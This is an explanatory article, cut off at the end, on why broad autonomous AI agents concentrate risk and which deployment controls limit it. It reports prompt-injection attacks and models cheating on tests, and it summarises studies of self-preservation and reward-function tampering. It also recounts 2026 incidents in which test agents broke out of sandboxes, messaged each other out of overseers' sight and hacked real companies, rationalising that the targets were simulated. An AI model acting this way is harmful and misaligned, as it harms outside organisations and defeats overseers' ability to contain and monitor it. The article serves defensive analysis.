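# Risk concentration in general-purpose AI agents, and the controls for deploying them

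## What a general-purpose autonomous agent is

A general-purpose autonomous agent is an AI system that can take on many kinds of task and uses tools, such as a web browser, a database or an e-mail account, to pursue a goal over many steps. It runs on a broadly capable model, today nearly always a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Given an instruction such as "find out why the website is slow and fix it", an agent can search the server's records, change the code, test the change and put it into service, and the person who gave the instruction may see only the result. A chatbot using the same model answers a question and waits for the next one.

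Broad ability, wide access and freedom to act make such agents useful, but also hard to deploy safely. A program that only sorts invoices can fail only at that task, while such an agent can fail at anything its access touches, and at several things at once. An agent's reach is everything it could read, change or trigger with its current access (security guidance calls this the "blast radius"). Risk concentration means that many possible harms depend on one point of failure, so they can happen together.

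### The loop and the parts

An agent differs from other software built on a language model because it works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps. The agent plans how to make progress, acts on its environment with the tools it has, and observes the outcome before planning again. A coding agent that has to repair a failing test might open a file, edit a line, run the test, read the error message and try a different edit, without anyone having specified those steps in advance. A fixed pipeline that sends a document to a language model and files the answer has no such loop, so Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent, however good the model is. They use "plan" to mean only that the system produces output that people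 would call planning if a person had produced it, which implies nothing about understanding or intent.

The model does the planning, but it cannot act by itself because it only produces output such as text. A second component, the harness, runs the loop by turning the model's output into an action, carrying the action out and feeding the result back to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known harnesses. The harness can also hold an action back until a person approves it. Tools are the things the harness can operate, from a search engine to a payment system. Memory stores notes and records that the agent can consult later in a long task or in the next one. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens with which the agent logs in to other systems, so a database treats an agent with an employee's password the same as the employee.

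A payment leaves the account only when the harness passes text from the model to a payment tool, along with a valid credential. A company that buys an agent can rarely change the model, but it can often change which tools the agent has, whose credentials it uses, and which actions need approval. Deployment controls are measures like these that limit what an agent can do or how far a failure spreads.

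Two features beyond the basic loop make agents harder to keep track of. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, explains that designers can give an agent triggers, which are conditions that make it start acting. An incoming e-mail can therefore set an agent to work with no person present. Some agents can also create other agents to handle parts of a task.

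### Autonomy, generality and capability

An agent's autonomy, generality and capability can vary independently, so ranking agents by a single quantity called power conflates them. Autonomy is how far an agent decides on and carries out actions without a person's involvement. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines generality as the breadth of domains and tasks across which an agent can operate effectively. Capability is how well an agent performs, which researchers usually measure with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

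A bot that bids for advertising space is highly autonomous, but it can only bid, and it does so using fairly simple rules. It may place thousands of bids a day with nobody watching. A small chat model is general enough to answer questions about tax law, cooking or Portuguese grammar, but many of its answers will be poor, and it does nothing until someone types. A chess or Go engine plays better than any human but can't do anything else. Someone has to start the game, and the engine's moves affect only the board.

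Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately, rather than treating it as an automatic result of greater capability. This is plausible because the harness can make the same model, with the same tools, ask for approval before every action or before none. Yet most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out, and those give little idea of how much a particular agent involves its user.

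Capability and autonomy are not completely independent. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework from inside a large enterprise, grades an agent's technical capability and its permitted autonomy on separate scales, but sets a maximum autonomy for each grade of capability. This seems right, because an agent with more freedom than it can handle mostly makes mistakes that no one is there to catch. An organisation can always give a capable agent less freedom than it could handle.

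Unlike other AI systems, a general-purpose agent has a good measure of capability, generality and autonomy. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues against building systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts. Aguirre wrote that AI systems of the time might be capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. The coding and research agents of 2026 no longer fit neatly into any of these categories, though they still fall well short of the combination that worries Aguirre.

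### What an agent may do and what it can do

An agent's permissions are what someone has authorised it to do. Its affordances are the resources and opportunities in its environment that let it affect the world, whether or not anyone authorised their use. A cleaner with a master key has permission to clean the offices, but the key also lets the cleaner look at every document left on a desk.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed the difference between permissions and affordances when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR counts such behaviour as cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows.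 It detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had run on the same harness, though it believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also influence the rate. The episode shows that a rule in an agent's instructions can withdraw a permission without removing the affordance. It also suggests that affordances matter more as models improve, because a model must be able to find a flaw in a computer system before it can exploit it.

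Outsiders can exploit an agent's affordances too, commonly through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. This works because the user's request, web pages and e-mails all reach the language model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing e-mail containing a malicious prompt that makes an e-mail-monitoring agent download malware. The attacker needs only an address to write to, not a password or a flaw in the mail program. A web page can work equally well, because a search brings its text into the material the agent is working with. The agency recommends filtering and checking everything an agent takes in, but says these controls only partially mitigate the problem.

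If nobody can guarantee that an agent will ignore the wrong instruction, its access can still be restricted to limit what it could do by obeying. Least privilege, a long-standing rule of computer security, holds that a system should get only the access its present task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate lists ordinary breaches of this rule, such as a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an e-mail assistant that can write to any inbox. It also describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has write access across the whole file system. A malicious insider tells it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its access covers both. Access also needs a time limit because, if a system checks it only at start-up, an attacker can go on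 using an approval that should have lapsed.

### How people use agents in 2026

To learn how agents are being deployed, Reid and colleagues consulted representatives of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. Their account describes the market in mid-2026 in general terms, but it does not show how common each kind of deployment is because they did not conduct a survey.

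Organisations mostly use general-purpose agents internally. Employees use them to write software, do multi-step research, and arrange meetings and bookings. People can check the output of these tasks by reading it, and programs can test code. Suppliers have also begun to build agents into everyday office software, which gives access to people who never sought one out. Few organisations deliberately connect agents across different business functions, although coding agents do divide work among subagents.

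Customer-facing agents are much more limited. They turn submitted documents into structured records, or answer queries by following a handbook, and they refuse when they find no relevant source. A mistake here damages a company's reputation and, in sectors such as finance, possibly its standing with a regulator. Reid and colleagues could not yet identify a viable use for a flexible, highly autonomous agent that faces customers. Most of the start-ups they knew of also sold tightly limited agents, even though they expected start-ups to have more appetite for risk.

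Consumers, by contrast, use agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes, which pursue open-ended requests with a high degree of autonomy. People connect OpenClaw to their e-mail, calendars and messaging accounts. A company's risk department would want to review such an arrangement first, but a private user simply approves it, having accepted the risk or never thought about it. Some of these agents now use companies' customer services, so a business can end up dealing with autonomous agents it never chose to deploy.

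### How long a task agents can finish alone

The most widely used measure of what agents can do unaided is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is calculated. METR first estimates how long a skilled person takes to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent runs, which is usually several times less. A 50% chance at that length also does not mean that the agent succeeds half the time on each task. An agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of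 the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The newest figures come from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its main result, reported by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, is that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer.

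The numbers are much lower for everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes researchers who run coding agents all day, often several at once, on well-defined tasks under human direction. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November those agents were completing 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. Results varied widely around that average, with the agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models.

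The gap is wider at an 80% success rate than at 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used scores on a general capability index to estimate METR-style horizons for the models that OpenAI and Google use internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's estimate for the best models available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, and implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam acknowledges objections, including that the index may not be the ideal measure and that Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be well ahead.

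These results are compatible because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while real work depends on unwritten context. The internal figures are the better guide for deciding what to delegate to an agent, but even they may overstate its reliability. An agent that moves money needs to be right far more than 80% of the time. METR doesn't publish a horizon at 99% reliability, because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short.

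### The invoice agent

Suppose that a company hands the processing of its supplier invoices to a single general-purpose agent, the invoice agent for short. The case is hypothetical but not far-fetched. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent to which an organisation has granted broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contract repositories, in order to reduce friction. The invoice agent has five tools:

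- It reads the e-mail that suppliers send to the accounts department, including attachments.
- It queries the finance database, which holds purchase orders, supplier records and bank details.
- It browses the open web.
- It writes and runs code.
- It releases payments from the company's bank account.

It holds working credentials for the mailbox, the database and the payment system, and one model in one harness operates all five tools.

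## Why breadth and autonomy in one agent concentrate risk

Suppose three clerks used to do the invoice agent's work. One read the suppliers' e-mail, another checked each invoice against the purchase orders, and a third released the payments. An attacker who fooled the clerk reading the e-mail could do only what that clerk could do. The invoice agent does all three jobs with one model, so an attacker who fools the model can use the mailbox, the database and the bank account together. Honest mistakes can also spread across all three jobs. If the agent mistakes two suppliers for the same firm, it may look up the wrong order, accept the wrong invoice and pay the wrong account, and each step will seem to confirm the one before.

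### One failure reaches every connected system

A language model that follows a bad instruction in a chat window produces bad text, but if it has tools, the same small error can expose data, run a program or move money. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security research on agents, calls this "authority amplification via tools". It is an example of the confused deputy problem, known to computer scientists since the 1980s, in which an outsider gets a program to misuse authority that the outsider lacks. The invoice agent's credentials are genuine, so the bank has no reason to refuse a payment that the agent requests on a fraudster's behalf. Broad or long-lasting permissions make this worse because they give the agent more authority that an outsider can misuse.

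Breadth also gives an attacker more ways in. An attacker may be able to use any source of text the agent reads to target any system it can act on. An agent that reads from ten sources and acts on ten systems has a hundred possible combinations of source and target, while ten agents that each read from one source and act on one system have ten in total. According to an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, if an agent combines untrusted content with tools and powerful credentials, prompt injection can become one link in an attack on an organisation's whole infrastructure.

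### Harmless permissions, harmful combinations

Some harms need two permissions. An agent can leak suppliers' bank details only if it can both read them and send data out. The invoice agent can read them, and its web access lets it send them out. It could put the bank details into a web address and request that page, and the site's owner would find them in the server's log. A manager who reviewed the two permissions separately might reasonably have approved each one.

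*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines semantic privilege escalation as a series of tool calls that are each authorised but whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to authorise. The attacker doesn't need a software flaw, and checking permissions one call at a time won't catch the escalation because every call passes. The agent can also gain more access as it works. For example, a coding agent might find a password in a configuration file and use it to log in to another server, with each step looking like sensible progress on the task.

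The number of tool combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. The invoice agent's five tools make ten pairs, and twenty tools would make 190, not counting longer sequences. Most of these pairs are harmless, but someone has to identify the harmful ones. The risk also depends on which tools the agent chooses, since it may be able to look up the same order with either a read-only query or an administrator's account. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) investigates whether agents tend to pick the more privileged tool in such cases, a question mostly neglected by earlier research, which focused on controls around the agent.

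### Work without handovers

Accountants have long separated the job of requesting a payment from the job of releasing it, so that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice and a colleague may notice a careless employee's mistake. Handovers between departments often provide similar checks unintentionally. Much of the appeal of a general-purpose agent is that it can finish the whole job without handovers, but this also removes the checks they provide.

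The newsletter Agentic Congruence suggests asking whether an agent can both initiate and approve an action, as an auditor would ask about an employee. The invoice agent can do both. An article on longform.social adds that agents go through a workflow without the friction, fatigue or unease that makes people slow down when it matters. Both are practitioners' opinions with no study behind them, but the case for separating duties is much older than AI and doesn't depend on how agents work internally.

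Breadth can also lower the chance of a failure, even as it increases the damage when one happens. People at handovers approve things without reading them and make mistakes when they copy figures from one system to another. An agent that sees both the e-mail and the purchase order may catch a forged invoice that a clerk who sees only one of them would pass on. A second agent could take over the approval, but two agents built on the same model may miss the same forgery.

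### Abilities the task does not need

Matching invoices to orders takes reading, arithmetic and some common sense. The developer trained one model for many customers, so the model inside the invoice agent can also write software, compose a persuasive letter to the bank and look for flaws in computer systems. The agent doesn't need these abilities to match invoices, but someone who hijacks it can use them, and so can the agent itself if it tries to get around an obstacle.

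A list of permissions can understate an agent's reach. The model that METR caught cheating used skills that are valuable in software engineering. An invoice agent with the same skills and a tool for running code might reach systems that nobody meant to connect to it. The company can't easily remove those skills from the model, but it can ask whether the invoice agent needs to run code.

### Less time to step in

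The damage from a runaway process depends on how many actions it takes per minute, how many minutes pass before someone stops it, and how much harm each action does. If a clerk makes a wrong payment every five minutes and a colleague notices after half an hour, the company has lost six payments. An agent that makes one every ten seconds would have made 180 in the same time, so the colleague would have to notice within a minute to keep the loss at six.

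Autonomy also tends to lengthen the delay before a person notices a mistake. An agent that starts when an e-mail arrives may be working at three in the morning, and a person who sees only finished results won't notice a mistake halfway through. Broad access then increases the harm each action can do.

### Ten systems, one agent or ten

To see how giving one agent access to many systems changes the odds of losing them, suppose that a company has ten systems and can run them with either one agent that has access to all ten or ten agents that each have access to one. Each agent has a 1% chance of failing over some period, a failing agent loses every system it can reach, and the ten agents fail independently. These figures are illustrative.

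| | One agent with ten systems | Ten independent agents with one system each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of systems lost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 1% | about 9.6% |
| Chance of losing two or more | 1% | about 0.4% |
| Chance of losing all ten | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Expected harm, if harm grows with the square of the systems lost | 1 | about 0.11 |

One agent with a 1% chance of losing ten systems has an expected loss of 0.1 systems, the same as ten agents that each have a 1% chance of losing one. If the ten agents fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is far higher, at about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). But the chance that all ten fail and every system is lost is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, compared with 1% for the single agent.

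Which arrangement is better depends on how harm grows with the number of systems lost. If losing one system is as bad as losing several, perhaps because any loss obliges the company to make the same embarrassing public announcement, the single agent is much better. If each lost system adds the same harm, the two arrangements are equally good. The ten agents are better if losses make each other worse, as they often do in a company. For example, staff who lose the mailbox can still check payments against the database, but if they also lose the database and the bank records, they have nothing left to check against.

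The last row of the table uses the square of the number lost as a simple example of such harm. The single agent has a 1% chance of causing 10² = 100 units of harm, so its expected harm is 1. For the ten agents, expected harm is the variance of the number lost plus the square of its mean, which is 0.099 + 0.01 = 0.109. The single agent would need a failure rate of about 0.11%, roughly nine times lower, to match them.

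Two of the calculation's assumptions favor the ten agents over the single broad one. Real agents may share a weakness, such as the same underlying model, and then they don't fail independently. A broad agent's failure also doesn't always affect every system it can reach. For example, a mistyped amount affects only one supplier. The calculation fits a hijacking best, because an attacker who controls the agent can deliberately move on to the next system.

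### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) makes a similar argument about society as a whole. In Aguirre's view, the danger is greatest where high autonomy, generality and intelligence meet. Aguirre reasons that people are so effective because they combine all three, so a machine that combined them at the same level could replace people wholesale instead of helping them. Developers also train such systems rather than programming them line by line, so they can't reliably predict what the systems will do to reach a goal. Aguirre expects that a system that surpassed people in speed and understanding would end up taking power from its owners, including those who built it to gain power.

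*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, proposes "Tool AI" as the alternative. It argues that systems with only one of the three properties are the least worrying, that systems with two are more useful but need serious effort to manage, and that nobody should build a system with all three at full strength. A tool can still hurt people, but Aguirre compares that danger to a chainsaw's rather than a pet tiger's.

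Aguirre wants even powerful tools to be "strictly controllable". This requires people to stay closely involved and make the important decisions themselves. Where a system does act on its own, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do, giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish figures such as the mean time between failures. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can eventually provide such guarantees for AI, for instance by showing that a person can always switch a system off, but at the time of writing it worked only for quite short programs and simple properties.

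Developers could also build a capable system from several limited parts. To process invoices, a language model might extract the figures, an ordinary program might match them to the purchase orders, and a person might release the money. This would bring back the handovers that the single agent removed. Aguirre acknowledges, however, that the whole system could still be highly general and capable, so its safety depends on how the parts connect. If every part can call every other part without a check, the system has much the same reach as one broad agent.

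Aguirre concedes that this path has drawbacks. Cures for diseases would take longer, for example, which Aguirre calls "a real cost", and the chapter's answer to whether society can manage even Tool AI is "a clear…maybe". Aguirre argues for waiting because humanity could still build the more powerful systems later, once it knows how to do so safely, but might not recover from building them too early. To enforce the limit, *Keep the Future Human*'s executive summary proposes tracking and capping the computing power used for AI, regulating riskier systems more strictly, and imposing strict liability on developers who combine all three properties, so that they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

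Aguirre's limit is of little help to a company choosing an agent today, because it applies at the level of top human experts and the invoice agent could empty a bank account with much less ability than that. The underlying idea is more useful, since a company can often make an agent safer by limiting one property, such as autonomy, while keeping the others.

### Why an agent might seek power

The failures discussed so far come from mistakes or from outsiders. The argument about loss of control concerns the agent's own goals. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop an AI system. The argument starts from the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. The thesis is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An agent can achieve more if it keeps running, has more resources and avoids interference,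 so a sufficiently capable planner would tend to pursue these things even if nobody asked it to.

The invoice agent's instruction might be to pay every valid invoice on time. A shutdown for maintenance would make some payments late, and so would a spending limit. An agent that planned far enough ahead would have a reason to avoid both, even if it had no fear of death or wish to dominate. If it also had broad access, it would already have some of the resources it needed to avoid them.

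The argument applies only to systems that meet certain conditions, which *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarises from an influential report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It must also make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model must represent with reasonable accuracy what gaining and keeping power would achieve. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a thermostat, which has a goal but meets none of these conditions.

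Others have tried to fill in the steps. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open, which is a form of seeking power. But the proof covers optimal behaviour, and a trained language model may not behave optimally. Ngo and colleagues explain how a bad goal might arise. People reward a model for answers that look good to them, so a model that understands its situation could learn to behave well when it expects to be checked and exploit flaws in the rewards when it doesn't. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out the argument to criticise it, distinguishes a sudden takeover from a gradual one in which AI systems accumulate resources over time.

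The argument explains what a capable agent with a fixed goal would have reason to do, but experiments are needed to establish whether agents built on language models have such goals.

### What the experiments have found

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties that the theoretical literature links to loss of control. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments in total.

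Three authors rated each piece of evidence on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the property itself, for example deception rather than memorised text. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. Evidence counted as speculative if it received a single "insufficient" rating, and as weak evidence for or against the property if its ratings were mostly cautious.

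| Property | What it means | Assessments | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and pursuing goals independently | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that gave good results in training | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
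| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how rewards measure success | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in order to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues sum up the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not how likely loss of control is. Only one of the 25 assessments received a stronger label, and that one counted against situational awareness.

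Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in scenarios that threatened them with shutdown, and models took harmful actions to preserve themselves. But the scenarios made the harmful action the only way to keep pursuing the goal, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some then rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to do so. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. Two studies of self-replication disagree. One reported that models succeeded, while the other found that they fell short on the necessary subtasks.

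The ratings depend partly on the rater's standards. Under stricter standards, most of the properties would drop to speculative, while under more generous ones, agency and strategic deception would become highly plausible and situational awareness would move from weakly implausible to weakly plausible. The authors also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published *Keep the Future Human*, so the modest verdict doesn't come from people inclined to dismiss the risk.

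A more serious limitation is that the assessment covers models only up to mid-2025, and the agents that companies deploy now are considerably more capable. The finding against situational awareness in particular should not reassure anyone about current models. More recently, METR detected cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol that is close to reward hacking, though this evidence also comes from a test environment.

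Uuk and colleagues also judged each property separately and did not model how the properties combine. Their results therefore largely don't test Aguirre's central claim that the danger lies in the combination. Better evidence may be hard to get, because a fully realistic test of whether an agent can escape control could itself be dangerous. These gaps in the evidence don't affect the mechanisms in the invoice example, which need only an ordinary error or a successful attack.

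### Whether capability brings power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the inference that a highly capable AI system will also be powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and a later guide to the essay, they argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which a system has only if people connect it to something. Benefits and harms therefore arise when someone deploys AI, not when someone develops it, so people can set limits at many points. Because many of those limits lie outside the system, it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI systems without first aligning them (ensuring that they pursue the goals their developers intend), and that such control doesn't look particularly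 hard.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people's power comes more from authority and trust than from brilliant scheming. Presidents, for example, are powerful because millions of people accept the government they lead. Similarly, the invoice agent can move money because the bank accepts its credential, and a far more intelligent agent without the credential could not make the same request.

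But the example also shows the limits of the reply, because companies hand over credentials when an agent is useless without them. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid AI progress, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the least cautious users will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two sides disagree about how much people have already delegated to AI, as well as how much they will delegate in the future.

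More recent figures suggest that many organisations are withholding little from agents. Industry data from a 2026 security conference, reported by longform.social, show that 37% of organisations had deployed agents or were actively testing them, while only 3% had broad security controls designed for agents. O'Reilly reports that Verizon found the share of employees using unapproved AI tools had tripled to 45%, although not all of those tools are agents. These figures don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe what people can and should do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise notes that deployers can already use established measures such as sandboxes, least privilege and monitoring, but this reply is reassuring only for companies that use them.

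Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves. A more immediate problem is that a capable agent may be able to gain power that nobody gave it. Suppose the company removes the invoice agent's authority to pay new accounts, and the bank requires a person's signature for them. The agent can then pay a new account only by finding a flaw in the payment system or persuading the person to sign. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the two persuasion studies that Uuk and colleagues assessed, models did outperform their baselines, but the experimental conditions may not resemble an accounts department. The signature is still worth requiring, because without it a single deceptive e-mail could be enough to get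 a new account paid.

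## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

In July and August 2026, several organisations disclosed that agents had gained access nobody meant to give them during tests of how well AI models attack or defend computer systems. In a common version of these tests, called capture the flag, an agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they often switch off the filters that stop customers from using it for hacking. Containing the agent then depends on the environment it runs in, and these environments failed in different ways.

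### A barrier that agents broke

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a flag. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. The sandboxes had no internet access, but the agents could all install software from a shared internal package store that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the store to get online.

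The agents also used the store to leave each other messages, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

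Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took working credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that they also used passwords or keys already exposed on the internet to access accounts on four other services. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

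OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop this. An agent left the first note in the package store on 12 May, and an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI acknowledges that its on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. In early July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the agents' message board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents.

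The delay seems to have come more from a failure to understand the alerts than from a lack of them, since the leaders responsible for the response in July did not know what the message board meant. OpenAI has since locked away the research model and removed the package store from these environments. It now requires automated monitors to check the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever those models use tools in training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

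Agents probably had at least one other meeting place besides the package store. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on a German website over six weeks, probably during internal tests. Outside researchers made this public in September.

### Openings left by mistake

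Anthropic's agents reached the internet without having to break out of their test environment. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three intrusions into other organisations. It described them nine days after the disclosure in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and found a fourth in August. In each case, the agent had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and was told it had no internet access. But the test environment, built by the security firm Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

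| Model | What it reached | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to outside parties | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with a name like the fictional target's, including several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious software package it had published, and a security company's database | Concluded that the internet was simulated and continued |
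| Internal research model | An unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the company was real and stopped |

Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. The earliest of the first three cases was from April. The intrusion by the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, so it went undiscovered for about seven months.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had arguably good reason to think that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation in September. Its researchers had resumed the Mythos 5 run from several points, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic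 now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. Even the research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

This is a problem for anyone who supervises agents by reading their reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the model's reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. OpenAI had more encouraging results with its own reasoning monitors, which it estimates would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

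Anthropic paused its cyber tests and added a monitor that blocks an attempt to leave the test environment before the action runs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also now asks outside testers to cut off the internet by default and check that every task has a solution. It asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be wrong.

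Irregular was also running the test in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access and that the model then exploited a security flaw (statement quoted by Willison, 2026). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the model also changed the company's internal systems. Meta promised a full retrospective when it confirmed the case to Fortune (2026) on 5 August. Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the incidents but maintained that a full test of a model's hacking ability requires internet access (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). Anthropic and Meta tested their models separately, but they relied on the same supplier, so both were exposed to its mistakes.

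The mildest case involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The American start-up Frontier Security was testing it on defensive security tasks and did not expect it to have internet access. The model found that it could reach GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It downloaded and read the benchmark's answers but did not hack anyone (The Next Web, *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox*, 2026).

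*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the model or the test environment was at fault. They can both be at fault, since the sandbox had a gap and the model used it to cheat. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Its developer, Moonshot, can improve the next version but cannot add safeguards to copies people already have, so whoever runs those copies is responsible for containing them.

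### Access given on purpose

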